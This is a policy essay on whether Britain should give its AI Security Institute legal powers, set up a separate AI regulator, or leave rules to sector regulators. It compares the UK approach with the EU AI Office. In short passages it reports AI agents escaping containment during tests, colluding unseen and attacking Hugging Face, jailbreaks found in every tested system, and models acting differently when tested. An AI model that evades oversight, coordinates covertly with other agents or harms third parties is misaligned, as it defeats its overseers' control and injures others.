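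The paper did not propose writing a right of access into the Act itself. It recommended that Parliament let expert bodies and government departments decide the details of model access and which models to cover, because both would change quickly. At the time, the EU's AI Act used a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training. An American executive order used 10^26, ten times as many, and California's proposed SB 1047 used a training cost of $100 million.

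Each of these measures can miss a dangerous model, because training gets cheaper and someone can train a small model specifically to do harm. According to the paper, regulators would therefore combine several measures and update them. Delegating the details makes a law last longer, but the most contested part, what a company must hand over, could then stay unsettled after the Act passes.

### The promised bill

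In its manifesto for the July 2024 election, Labour pledged binding regulation for the handful of companies that develop powerful AI models. After winning, it said in that month's King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for Parliament, that it would seek to legislate for those developers, but it did not list an AI bill.

The planned short bill would have required companies to hand over their models for AISI to test, according to The Guardian. Nine companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, had already agreed in November 2023 to let governments test their models (Jackson, 2025, *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill to Appease Trump Camp*), and the bill would have turned such promises into law. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said he would legislate within the next year.

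In February 2025 the government put the bill off until at least the summer. Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* gives conflicting accounts from Labour sources of how far the work had got. One said there were still no firm proposals. Another said a bill had been ready before Christmas, but ministers had held it back because it might make Britain less attractive to AI companies. Both may be partly right, since officials can draft a bill before ministers agree on what it should do.

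Ministers also worried about the new American administration. At a summit in Paris that month, the US vice-president, JD Vance, attacked Europe for "excessive regulation". Jackson reports that Chi Onwurah, the Labour chair of the Commons science committee, said in March that her committee had asked the science minister whether criticism from Vance and Elon Musk explained the missing bill.

By June, Kyle had dropped the short bill and planned a "comprehensive" one for the next session of Parliament, The Guardian reported, which meant a delay of at least another year. The new bill would cover copyright as well as safety, which tied a fairly simple duty on a few companies to one of the hardest disputes in technology policy. The government was then fighting the House of Lords over whether AI companies could train models on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out, and musicians including Elton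 John and Paul McCartney had joined the campaign against the government's plan.

The new session began in 2026 without the comprehensive bill, and the plan lapsed. In a Lords debate in June 2026, a minister again defended regulation by sector, saying that sector regulators were "best placed to know what those risks are".

The government's tone changed after that summer's hacking incidents. In August, Narayan told Reuters that he would consider regulation and that public safety mattered more than "obsessing only with the mechanism", according to ITPro. In October he promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, replied that the announcement contained "no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. A week later ministers tabled a clause on AI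 cyber incidents, according to Telecompaper, but the promised law on testing has still not appeared.

The published reasons for these delays are about trade, investment and copyright. They contain little evidence that ministers had found compulsory testing unworkable. But Britain still depends on American companies, and any new bill would face the same pressure.

### The 2026 amendments

Some members of the Lords tried to give AISI statutory powers sooner by amending the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the duties of essential services and some digital companies to protect their computer systems. Lord Tarassenko, an Oxford engineering professor who belongs to no party, sought three amendments on these powers (12, 85 and 86), according to the legal news site Mondaq.

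Amendment 12 in the list of amendments to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would make "the Artificial Intelligence Security Institute" a source of guidance for digital service providers, alongside the Information Commission, the data protection regulator. It would apply "when they rely on an AI product or service within the UK". According to Tarassenko's explanatory note, the aim is to make these providers follow both bodies' guidance when they manage risks to their systems.

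This would give AISI's advice legal weight but would not give AISI access to any models. The duty falls on companies that use AI in their services, so it would affect developers only indirectly. For example, a cloud company that had to follow AISI's guidance might refuse to buy a model that AISI had not tested.

Mondaq traces the three amendments to events such as the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate. They exchanged 70,000 messages and files over several days without anyone noticing, and about 700 of the agents carried out a cyber-attack.

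The agents' escape from a test is a good argument against relying only on regulation at the point of use, because there was no customer or finished product for a sector regulator to examine. But a right to test models before release would not necessarily have prevented the escape, because the fault lay partly in how the company ran its own tests. AISI would need a right to inspect the company's practices.

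In a January debate, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, pointed to an espionage campaign using AI agents that Anthropic had detected in September 2025, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026). In August he tabled a clause that would give AISI the legal power to set safety standards for certain frontier systems and inspect both the systems and "the practices of persons developing or deploying them". If a system fell short, AISI could order the company to fix, restrict or suspend it. These powers would apply only when a system's capabilities put essential services at material risk, and ministers would have to write rules for appeals.

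Baroness Kidron, a film director and independent peer, proposed the strictest version. Her clause lists "red lines" for AI, such as evading shutdown, copying itself or helping non-state groups develop biological weapons. An AI product within the bill's scope would have to be "assessed and approved by the Artificial Intelligence Security Institute before it is made available" in Britain.

That would turn AISI into a licensing body, although it has never been willing to declare any system safe. The standard would also be very hard to meet. Companies would have to show that their products were "not capable" of crossing the lines, but by December 2025 AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. A strict reading of the clause might have kept every highly capable model off the British market.

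Peers considered the amendments in Grand Committee, which does not vote and accepts an amendment only if nobody objects. The committee appears to have dealt with all three of Tarassenko's by early September, because UK Parliament's next list of amendments starts at number 92C. Peers may not have agreed to them, since members usually withdraw amendments at this stage after hearing the minister's reply. AISI still has no statutory powers.

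### Cooperation

AISI has got its best results when companies gave it more than any law would probably require, as OpenAI did in 2025. A company legally required to hand over its models might pass AISI's requests to its lawyers and provide only the legal minimum. Its engineers might also be less frank about weaknesses if AISI could use what they said to suspend a product. The Tony Blair Institute opposed making AISI a regulator for this reason.

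Supporters of a legal right can reasonably reply that the law can set a minimum and leave companies free to offer more. It can also keep investigation separate from punishment, for instance by having a different body enforce the rules. The companies do not seem to see every binding rule as hostile. People from Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta contributed to the Tony Blair Institute's paper, although they did not necessarily agree with all of it.

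The objection is therefore much stronger against the Clement-Jones and Kidron clauses than against a right to test alone. Under either clause, the scientists who ask a company for help would also decide whether it could keep selling its product.

In August 2026 Narayan said that only Britain and the United States had access to frontier models before release, although parts of the EU's AI Act that require testing had just come into effect, ITPro reported. If he was right, Britain had secured by agreement access that the EU had not yet secured by law. But it was too early to judge what the EU rules could achieve.

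### Companies abroad

Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so a British law that applies to them would be harder to enforce than to pass. The Tony Blair Institute thought fines would have limited effect on companies' behaviour and that Britain could hardly block a release worldwide without help from other countries. Delaying a model only in Britain would do little for safety, because criminals elsewhere could still use it to attack British targets. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and more staff in Britain than any other developer, so a British law might bind it most tightly.

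A company could also respond by keeping its product out of the country. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI finding that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Smith blames regulation, but Britain had no AI Act, so its 7% must have other causes, such as data protection rules or commercial choices. The extra four percentage points in the EU are a better rough guide to how a much broader law than Britain has considered affects releases, though they too may have several causes.

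Supporters can point out that Britain has things the companies want. The Tony Blair Institute suggested that the government could restrict access to public contracts or to national resources such as UK Biobank, a large collection of health data. It also proposed that Britain accept safety tests from other countries that had signed the Bletchley and Seoul declarations on AI safety, so that companies would not have to repeat them. That would make the law cheaper to obey and apply the argument against duplication to countries as well as regulators.

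A right to test models is useful even when Britain has no say over their release. If AISI learns that a model can break into poorly protected networks, the NCSC can warn hospitals and banks before attackers get the model.

A legal right to test models would work best when a company was reluctant to give AISI access, and would offer the least protection if the American government objected. Ministers worked with that government as well as the companies to keep AISI's access in autumn 2026. If a future administration told American developers not to share their models, a British Act would force them to disobey one government or the other, and most would probably obey their own.

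### Hiring

AISI grew quickly as a small team inside a department, with direct support from No 10. A statutory body needs a board, formal procedures and its own accounts. If it can order companies to do things, it also needs lawyers, records that a court will accept and a way to handle appeals. Some researchers who enjoy attacking a model's safeguards might not want to prepare evidence for a tribunal. The Tony Blair Institute expected a new regulatory function to take several years to set up.

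This is a prediction based on how public bodies usually work, and the effect could be the opposite. Ministers can close or move AISI at any time, as the break-up of DSIT showed, so a scientist considering leaving a well-paid job might prefer an employer that only Parliament can abolish. An Act could also give AISI freedom over pay and recruitment, though the Treasury would have to agree.

Parliament could avoid most of the disruption by giving the right of access to a minister and letting the minister appoint AISI's scientists to do the testing. Nobody would have to change employer, and AISI could start using the power almost at once. But the minister would decide when to use the power, and AISI would not get the independence the Tony Blair Institute wanted for it.

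## The case for a separate AI regulator advised by the institute

AISI gets its best results when companies tell it more than they have to, and they might stop if it could ban their products. One solution is to keep AISI as a research body and give the legal powers to another body. The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which called for an AI bill in November 2026, chose this design. *Guardrails for growth* (2026) sets out the committee's full plan, which centres on a new regulator, separate from AISI, that could delay or stop the release of a model.

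### Why the tester should not enforce

A body that approves a model has a reason to defend its decision. Suppose AISI licensed a model and later found that it could help people make a pathogen. To report the finding, AISI would have to admit a serious mistake, perhaps during a lawsuit. If another body had granted the licence, AISI's scientists could report the finding without admitting a mistake of their own. British aviation separates these roles. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch investigates crashes and the Civil Aviation Authority regulates airlines, so investigators are free to conclude that the regulator's rules contributed to a crash.

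Scientists and enforcers also need different things from a test. Scientists keep revising their methods and estimates, as AISI did when models' hacking skills improved faster than it had expected. But a company that could lose the right to sell a product needs to know in advance which test it must pass, and it will object if its rivals faced an easier one. If AISI's tests decided who could sell, its scientists would come under pressure to keep using old tests even after they were no longer adequate for newer models.

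Separating the two jobs would not fully solve the problem of candour. If AISI passes everything it learns to a regulator that can ban products, engineers have nearly as much reason to be guarded with AISI as if it issued the bans itself. Air accident law deals with this by limiting who can see records of investigators' interviews. AISI could have a similar rule for engineers' informal remarks, but it could hardly keep quiet about a dangerous model.

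Another difficulty is that AISI keeps its test questions secret so that nobody can train a model to pass them, but a company barred from releasing a product will want to see the evidence. The committee itself said that firms and the public should know who sets the limits, on what evidence, and what right they have to challenge them, according to SCL, the website of the Society for Computers & Law. A regulator that relied on AISI's secret tests would have to reveal them, persuade a tribunal to hear the case in private, or repeat the work with tests it could disclose.

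Some regulators do both jobs well enough. The MHRA assesses the evidence for a new medicine and can also take the medicine off the market. But drug companies must by law hand over their trial results, so the MHRA depends much less on goodwill than AISI, whose access to models is voluntary. The argument for separation would therefore weaken if Parliament made that access compulsory.

Despite the risks of combining the roles, the campaign group ControlAI proposed turning AISI into an independent regulator with the authority to set and enforce safety standards for frontier models. The government would not have to build a second expert body, but AISI would lose the protection it now gets from having no regulatory powers.

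### The committee's evidence

Select committees are cross-party groups of MPs who examine the work of government departments. They can question witnesses and publish recommendations but cannot make law. Seven of this committee's 11 members, including its chair, Liam Byrne, belong to the governing Labour Party.

The committee held its first hearing on AI safety on 13 October 2026. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic said they had left over safety concerns, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The MPs then put this evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. AISI and senior officials appeared last.

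According to SCL, the former employees described commercial pressure, restrictive contracts and financial penalties that can discourage staff from raising concerns. The companies told MPs that they would not release unsafe models. The committee also heard that independent evaluators have no guaranteed access to models, that incident reporting is fragmented, and that nobody can reliably recall some models once they are widely copied.

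People who resign in protest are not typical employees, and company representatives have reason to defend their employers. The committee's case doesn't depend on which group was more honest, because no British law would require developers to keep behaving well, even if all of them have so far.

The committee also made an economic case for regulation. It argued that people and businesses will not use AI widely unless they trust it, and that several incidents in which AI agents escaped from tests or got round safeguards had damaged that trust. It cited estimates from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth. The committee used the top of that range to calculate that the economy could be £400 billion larger after ten years. The bottom of the range gives roughly £120 billion. Both figures are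 estimates of what AI as a whole might add, and they do not show how much of the gain depends on having a regulator.

### Ten gaps

The committee listed ten gaps in British law and policy, which fall into four groups.

| What Britain lacks | The committee's gaps |
|---|---|
| Agreed limits | Definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds |
| Information | Legal access to models; independent verification of safety claims; safety evidence before release; compulsory incident reporting; protection for whistleblowers |
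| Control | Rules for training, containment and companies' internal use of new models; power to restrict or halt deployment; stronger safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse |
| Remedies | Clear liability and redress for people whom AI harms |

Half the gaps are about information. Parliament could close one of them by giving AISI a legal right to test models. It could also make incident reporting compulsory without creating a new regulator, although some body would have to punish companies that failed to report. Ministers could define acceptable risk, and courts could handle most claims for compensation. So the case for a new regulator rests mainly on the three gaps in control.

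The most unusual of these concerns AI systems that companies are still developing, which the committee wants safeguards to cover. Developers often use a new model themselves before they release it, for instance to write code or run experiments. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal work of this kind.

### Who would decide what

The committee would have ministers set the limits, with AISI's advice, because they answer to Parliament. To enforce those limits, according to SCL, the new regulator would have legal powers to:

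- require independent verification of a developer's safety claims;
- pause high-risk training and testing;
- delay or prohibit the deployment of a system;
- suspend a service when the risks cannot be controlled.

Suppose ministers banned companies from releasing any model that gives untrained people substantial help with making a pathogen. A developer would have to show that its new model stayed within this limit and let an independent evaluator check the evidence. AISI would advise on which tests were good enough, and might run its own. If the results were bad, the regulator could delay the release until the developer had improved the safeguards. The process would start again if the developer later made the model much more capable, because the committee wants a fresh assessment after any material change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use.

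Ministers have to decide how much risk from AI is acceptable, because scientists cannot settle that question by experiment. In AISI's virus trial, people with frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing workable laboratory instructions. Whether that is too high depends on how much a country values the models' benefits and how much danger it will tolerate.

In practice, though, ministers would rely on AISI to tell them which limits are measurable. It would be hard to set a threshold for a harm that AISI has no test for, such as a gradual loss of skills among junior doctors. AISI could therefore influence the rules a good deal without the power to make them.

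Independent evaluators would need to do much of the checking, since AISI cannot test every high-risk system. But an AI company that hires its own evaluator can choose a lenient one, so the regulator would probably have to approve or appoint evaluators. The committee hopes that evaluation services could become a significant British export industry.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee did not think a regulator would be enough on its own. It also wanted targeted laws, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention on AI safety. It acknowledged that most developers of advanced models are outside Britain's jurisdiction. A British regulator could order Google DeepMind to pause training in London, but would struggle to enforce the same order at a data centre in Texas. Its power to suspend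 services would reach further, because foreign companies need some permission to keep selling in Britain. Neither power would do much about an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

### The government's response

Governments normally take about two months to reply formally to a select committee, so a reply would be due in January 2027. The best indication so far of the government's position came on 30 November, when Byrne questioned Andy Burnham at the Liaison Committee, where select committee chairs question the prime minister.

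Burnham set out four principles, transcribed in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). People must be able to control AI systems and intervene when something goes wrong. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts, perhaps working inside the companies, must be able to check that developers are managing the risks. And AI should be a force for good, which includes keeping the models away from people who would misuse them.

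The second and third principles overlap with the gaps the committee identified in incident reporting and verification, and Byrne told Burnham that the principles echoed the committee's report. But none of the four principles includes a new regulator. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. He wants other countries to agree to the same principles in a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The committee also supports international rules, but it said ministers should not wait for them before acting at home.

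AISI had written to Burnham the day before, warning that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", although it stressed that it was highly uncertain. This is close to how the committee wants advice to work, with scientists describing a risk and an elected politician deciding how to respond. Under the committee's plan, Burnham could then have set a limit for the regulator to enforce, whereas under the current arrangements he could only ask the companies to cooperate.

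Byrne also said that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's published evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that people at the leading companies, including Anthropic, had told him that some intervention was needed.

Ministers have not ruled out a regulator. Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne in September that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". The Crime and Policing Act 2026 already lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, particularly about illegal AI-generated content, but they had made none by mid-October, according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026).

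### The AI Authority and other proposals

Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, proposed a central body for AI in a private member's bill in November 2023, three years before the committee did. Private member's bills are introduced by members of Parliament who are not ministers, and they seldom become law without the government's support.

The first clause of UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* would require ministers to create an AI Authority. Other clauses cover regulatory principles, "sandboxes" where companies can test products under supervision, AI officers in businesses, labelling, and public engagement. The Authority would make sure that regulators in different sectors were consistent and would look for gaps between them, according to Computing's *Artificial Intelligence regulation bill introduced in House of Lords*.

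The Authority and the committee's regulator would therefore do quite different jobs. Holmes wanted the Authority to coordinate the many existing regulators, so it would be more useful if a bank and a hospital faced inconsistent rules on the same AI product. The committee was concerned with a few powerful developers and wanted a regulator that could stop them. Its regulator would be more useful if a developer was about to release a model that could help terrorists.

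Holmes introduced the bill again on 4 March 2025, but it got no further than its first reading, a formality without debate, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025). In a Lords debate on 4 June 2026, recorded in Hansard (2026), he again called for a bill that would cover every sector and be based on broad principles.

In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights proposed the broadest regulator. According to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, this single independent body would take complaints about AI, monitor harms, write codes of practice and punish companies that broke the rules. The proposed law would cover everyone who designs, develops or deploys AI, with stricter duties for riskier systems. It would also ban some uses, such as subliminal techniques and some kinds of profiling.

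Holmes (2026) argues in *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* that the public supports his position, quoting the Ada Lovelace Institute's judgement that the present approach is "increasingly out of step with public attitudes". But people can support state powers over AI without supporting a separate regulator. To measure support for a separate regulator, pollsters would have to ask people to choose between a new regulator, a stronger AISI and existing regulators with more powers.

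### A central body to promote AI

People may also want a central body because they think existing regulators are too strict. The technology investor Matt Clifford, who wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan for the government in January 2025, worried that sector regulators might have too little incentive to promote innovation, since they get the blame when a new product hurts someone but little credit when it helps.

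The plan suggested that, if this proved true, the government should consider giving a central body the job of promoting innovation across the economy, with a higher tolerance for risk. The body could issue trial licences that overrode sector regulators' rules, and it would take on liability for the risks. For example, it might let a few hospitals try an AI note-taking tool that did not yet meet the MHRA's requirements. The plan proposed starting small, with particular uses of AI.

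Clifford's central body could weaken protections that the Joint Committee on Human Rights wants to strengthen. At a hearing published by UK Parliament, the committee's chair told the AI minister that critics already thought the plan put innovation ahead of effective regulation. How strict a new regulator was would therefore depend less on its name or size than on its legal duties and the ministers who appointed its leaders.

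Parliament could give one body both duties, as it has done with other regulators such as the FCA, which protects consumers and has a secondary objective to support competitiveness and growth. A combined AI regulator would have to settle conflicts between safety and growth case by case, mostly out of public view. The committee's plan would make ministers settle more of them openly when they set the limits.

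### The EU's AI Office

The European Union already has a central AI regulator. The EU's AI Act covers both the companies that make general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, and many uses of AI. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), whichever is higher (cash.ch, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*). The percentage therefore sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million. The Commission could fine a company with a turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million.

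The AI Office usually starts by asking for information. It can require a developer to send documents showing compliance with the Act, and can fine the developer for a false or misleading answer. If the information is insufficient, the office can do its own evaluation of the model, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

National authorities still oversee most particular uses of AI. The AI Office oversees the main exceptions, which are AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model and systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. For example, the AI Office is responsible for an assistant that OpenAI builds on its own model and sells, while a national authority enforces the rules for a recruitment tool that a small software company builds on the same model. A fault in the model could then involve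 both the AI Office and the national authority.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. In one set, it asked developers about safety, security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data or joined informal talks about compliance. The office titled the requests "Simple request for information", but Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, found them less simple than the title suggests.

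In October the office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, in which their AI agents had attacked other organisations during tests. By early December the Commission was still assessing the replies. It might open formal investigations that month or in January, according to Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, a Greek report citing Bloomberg's unnamed sources. The EU had taken only the first steps against either company four months after gaining its new powers.

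The case has also exposed a possible gap in the law. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reported that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, because some think it applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official said that the EU would not apply the rules during testing, but would do so if a model escaped from a test and affected the European market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The official gave the attack on Hugging Face as an example.

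If the official is right, European law applied to OpenAI's test only after it had gone wrong. The British committee wants its regulator to be able to pause a high-risk test before it goes wrong, which in this respect would be a stronger power than the one the official described.

The AI Office can also both evaluate a model and punish its developer, two jobs that the committee wants to separate. If the committee is right about candour, we would expect developers to tell the AI Office less than they tell AISI. Narayan's claim in August about who had access to models before release fits that prediction, but by then AISI had spent almost three years building relationships with the companies, while the AI Office had held its powers for only a few weeks.

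### Delayed and withheld models

A regulator that can block releases might also make British people and businesses wait for useful products. The best evidence is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 11% of model releases in the EU and 7% in Britain.

The researchers collected 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. They checked whether each model reached the EU and Britain later than the United States or not at all, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason.

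They found 68 delays and non-releases in all, apparently counting a model twice if its developer held it back from both places. GovAI tentatively attributed 56, or 82%, mainly to regulation. It attributed nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for local languages.

GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything, so the Act doesn't seem to explain the EU's extra four percentage points. Its rules for general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the study, and nobody could enforce them until after it ended. The main cause of delays seems to have been data protection law, especially the rules on training models with personal data. Britain and the EU have similar laws on this, but GovAI thinks the EU had more delays because its regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language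 models.

If two places with similar laws can have different numbers of delays, quick, clear guidance from the regulator may matter as much as the law itself. A new British regulator with too few staff to answer companies' questions could cause delays even if it never blocked a model.

Most of the delays probably did limited damage. Britain never had to wait for the model that ranked highest at the time on a standard index of capabilities. The EU waited once, when the web version of Claude 3 Opus arrived 71 days late, although software developers there could use the model immediately. Delays also became less common, and the researchers found no case in the first five months of 2026 of a company holding back a publicly released model from Britain or the EU.

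Meta also raised the averages considerably. It delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in Britain, so the combined rate for the other three companies must have been below the averages. Companies facing the same laws evidently made different choices.

The study relies on public explanations, and a company may blame a regulator rather than admit that a product isn't ready. It also counts delays without measuring their benefits. If a developer spends two months fixing a privacy problem, the delay may be worth it. A safety regulator would cause some delays on purpose, and a fair assessment would have to separate those from delays caused by confusion or slow paperwork.

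American policy may now matter more than European regulation. GovAI notes that US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw its widely available model Fable and a version of Mythos that it had offered to selected organisations. A British regulator could not prevent or reverse such withdrawals.

### Overlap and staff

How much a new regulator would duplicate existing work depends on its remit. Under the human rights committee's plan, the hospital with the AI note-taking tool, the tool's maker and the developer of the underlying model could all answer to the new body, while the ICO still dealt with patients' data and the MHRA with medical devices. Under the Commons committee's plan, the new regulator would deal mainly with the developers of designated high-risk systems, so it might never contact the hospital. Holmes's Authority could even reduce duplication if it persuaded the other regulators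 to agree on common rules.

Even the most narrowly designed regulator would compete with AISI for staff. It would need some people of its own who understand how models work, both to challenge developers' safety claims and to make good use of AISI's evidence. As an invented example, if a new regulator needed 40 technical specialists and recruited 20 of them from AISI, and AISI had about 120, AISI would lose a sixth of its specialists, probably including some of the most experienced.

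The committee was aware that skilled people are scarce and wrote that AISI's access to talent must be "protected and strengthened". A separate regulator would make this harder because it would need people with the same skills. AISI could lend staff to the regulator for a year or two at a time, which would be cheaper than building a second team. But the same people would then move between testing models and enforcing the rules, and companies might stop treating the two bodies as separate.

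Ministers object mainly that AI carries different risks in different settings. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says regulators should respond flexibly to how people use AI, without "rigid, one‑size‑fits‑all rules". Ministers also want regulation to support growth. When peers asked about AI legislation in July 2026, a minister pointed to a planned "regulation for growth Bill", according to the Lords proceedings.

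The objection about different settings is a good one against a single regulator for every use of AI. To write rules for both cancer scans and mortgage decisions, that regulator would need to know as much about medicine as the MHRA and as much about lending as the FCA. The objection is much weaker against the Commons committee's plan, because no sector regulator is now responsible for deciding whether a company may train or release a model that could help someone make a pathogen.

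## The case for leaving AI rules to sector regulators

The objection that AI carries different risks in different settings goes back to the Conservative government's March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. Labour has kept most of the resulting policy. A mistake by a chatbot that helps a hospital diagnose patients might kill someone, while a similar chatbot that sorts customers' questions for an online clothes shop might cause somebody to be sent the wrong jumper.

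Risks also vary within an industry. The government gave the example of software that spots superficial scratches on machinery. Such software may run in a power station, but it doesn't need as much scrutiny as software that controls a reactor. The government therefore did not want to label every use of AI in critical infrastructure as high-risk.

Supporters of sector regulation argue that the regulator that knows a particular use of AI best should judge its risks. That regulator can also weigh the harm of not using AI. Suppose a tool for reading scans misses 5% of tumours. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) can ask how many radiologists miss. If they miss 10%, keeping the tool out of hospitals would harm patients.

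Many existing laws already apply to AI. A lender that discriminates can break the Equality Act whether a person or a program made the decision. The government thought a new regulator for all sectors would add "complexity and confusion" and probably get in the way of existing regulators.

### How a principle becomes binding

The white paper's five principles have no legal force, because the government feared that rigid new requirements would hold back innovation and be hard to change as the technology improved. But existing laws require much of the same conduct.

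| Principle | What it asks for | Existing law with a similar demand |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, security and robustness | AI works reliably, and somebody keeps checking its risks | Makers of medical devices must show that they are safe |
| Appropriate transparency and explainability | People know when and how an organisation uses AI, and can understand its decisions well enough for the purpose | Organisations must tell people how they use their personal data |
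| Fairness | AI does not discriminate unfairly or undermine legal rights | The Equality Act 2010 bans discrimination |
| Accountability and governance | It is clear who is responsible for the system | Named executives at banks and insurers answer for their parts of the business |
| Contestability and redress | People can challenge a harmful decision | People can contest important decisions that software makes about them without meaningful human involvement |

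A regulator can use these laws to enforce a principle. Suppose a bank uses AI to decide who gets a loan, and the FCA wants to apply the accountability principle. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, a named executive is already responsible for lending. The FCA can tell banks that this responsibility includes AI, and its supervisors can then ask the executive who tested the system and who can switch it off. If the executive failed to take reasonable steps to control the system, the FCA can fine them. The FCA would base its legal case on the existing rules and would not need to mention the principle.

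The law firm Addleshaw Goddard lists other financial rules that regulators apply to AI in this way. They include the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and rules on outsourcing, managing the risks of banks' models, and keeping services running when something fails.

This approach works only if the regulator has a suitable law. Some regulators told the government that they lacked the legal basis to consider the principles, so the government expected to give regulators a legal duty to have "due regard" to them. The duty would have been weak, because a regulator could consider a principle and still decide that its sector needed no action. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that some regulators privately doubted the duty would affect their decisions (*Corrected oral evidence*,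 2023).

In February 2024 ministers announced in the UK government's consultation response, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), that they would do without the duty for the time being. Instead, they asked 14 regulators to publish their plans for AI by the end of April and offered regulators £10 million for tools and skills.

When an old law doesn't fit AI at all, Parliament can change it for one sector. Britain keeps its roads safe partly by licensing drivers, which doesn't help when software does the driving. Parliament addressed this in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 without writing rules for AI in banks or hospitals.

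### One hospital and three regulators

Suppose an English hospital buys an AI assistant that reads patients' notes and test results and suggests diagnoses. A small British company makes it, using a general-purpose model from an American developer. At least three regulators have some authority over the assistant or its use.

The MHRA starts with the product's intended purpose, meaning what the company says it is for. Software for diagnosing disease is a medical device, so the company must have evidence that the assistant is safe and does what the company claims. Unless the product falls into the lowest risk class, a separate approved body checks the evidence before the product goes on sale. The evidence might include how often the assistant misses a heart attack, whether it does worse for women than for men, and what the company will do when the developer updates the model.

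If the assistant proves dangerous, the MHRA can stop the company from selling it, but it cannot ban the underlying model from other uses. And if doctors put the same questions to an ordinary chatbot not marketed for diagnosis, the MHRA may have no medical device to regulate.

The ICO can examine what legal basis the hospital has for using patients' records, whether patients know about it, and whether the company or the developer keeps the records to train other models. Before starting, the hospital should assess the risks to patients' privacy. If the hospital breaks the law, the ICO can order it to stop using the data this way, which would in effect switch off the assistant. The ICO can also impose fines of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

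The Care Quality Commission (CQC) inspects hospitals and care homes in England. It can look at whether a hospital trains staff to use AI products, whether doctors check the products' suggestions, and whether anyone reports mistakes, but it doesn't approve the products themselves. The CQC can put conditions on a hospital's registration and, in extreme cases, cancel it, though cancellation would be a drastic response to one bad piece of software. The government did not include the CQC among the 14 bodies it asked for AI plans in 2024, although hospitals were already using AI.

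Between them, the three regulators can deal with most of what could go wrong for a patient. But none of the three would normally ask:

- whether the model could help somebody make a pathogen or break into a computer network;
- whether its developer can keep the model under control during training and internal tests;
- whether the model behaves differently when it detects a test, which could make the evidence about the assistant misleading;
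- whether a fault in the model also affects the banks, schools and other organisations that use it.

The MHRA could find out about some of these problems but could not fix them for everyone. Birtwistle explained that, unlike most regulators, it can look all the way up the supply chain to the developer. It could tell the developer that the model must not discriminate when it forms part of a medical device, but it could not make the developer correct the same bias when a bank uses the model.

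By February 2024 the government had accepted that its own sector-based approach would not be enough for the most capable general-purpose models. It set out a case for binding requirements on the few companies that develop them, while sector regulators would remain in charge of how people use AI.

### Testing AI with banks

The FCA has probably gone further than most regulators in working directly with companies on AI. In July 2025 it opened applications for AI Live Testing, in which firms test AI systems in real conditions with the regulator's help (FCA, 2025). It planned two groups of about five to ten firms. The first included NatWest, Monzo and Santander, according to Professional Paraplanner's *FCA announces second cohort for AI live testing* (2026).

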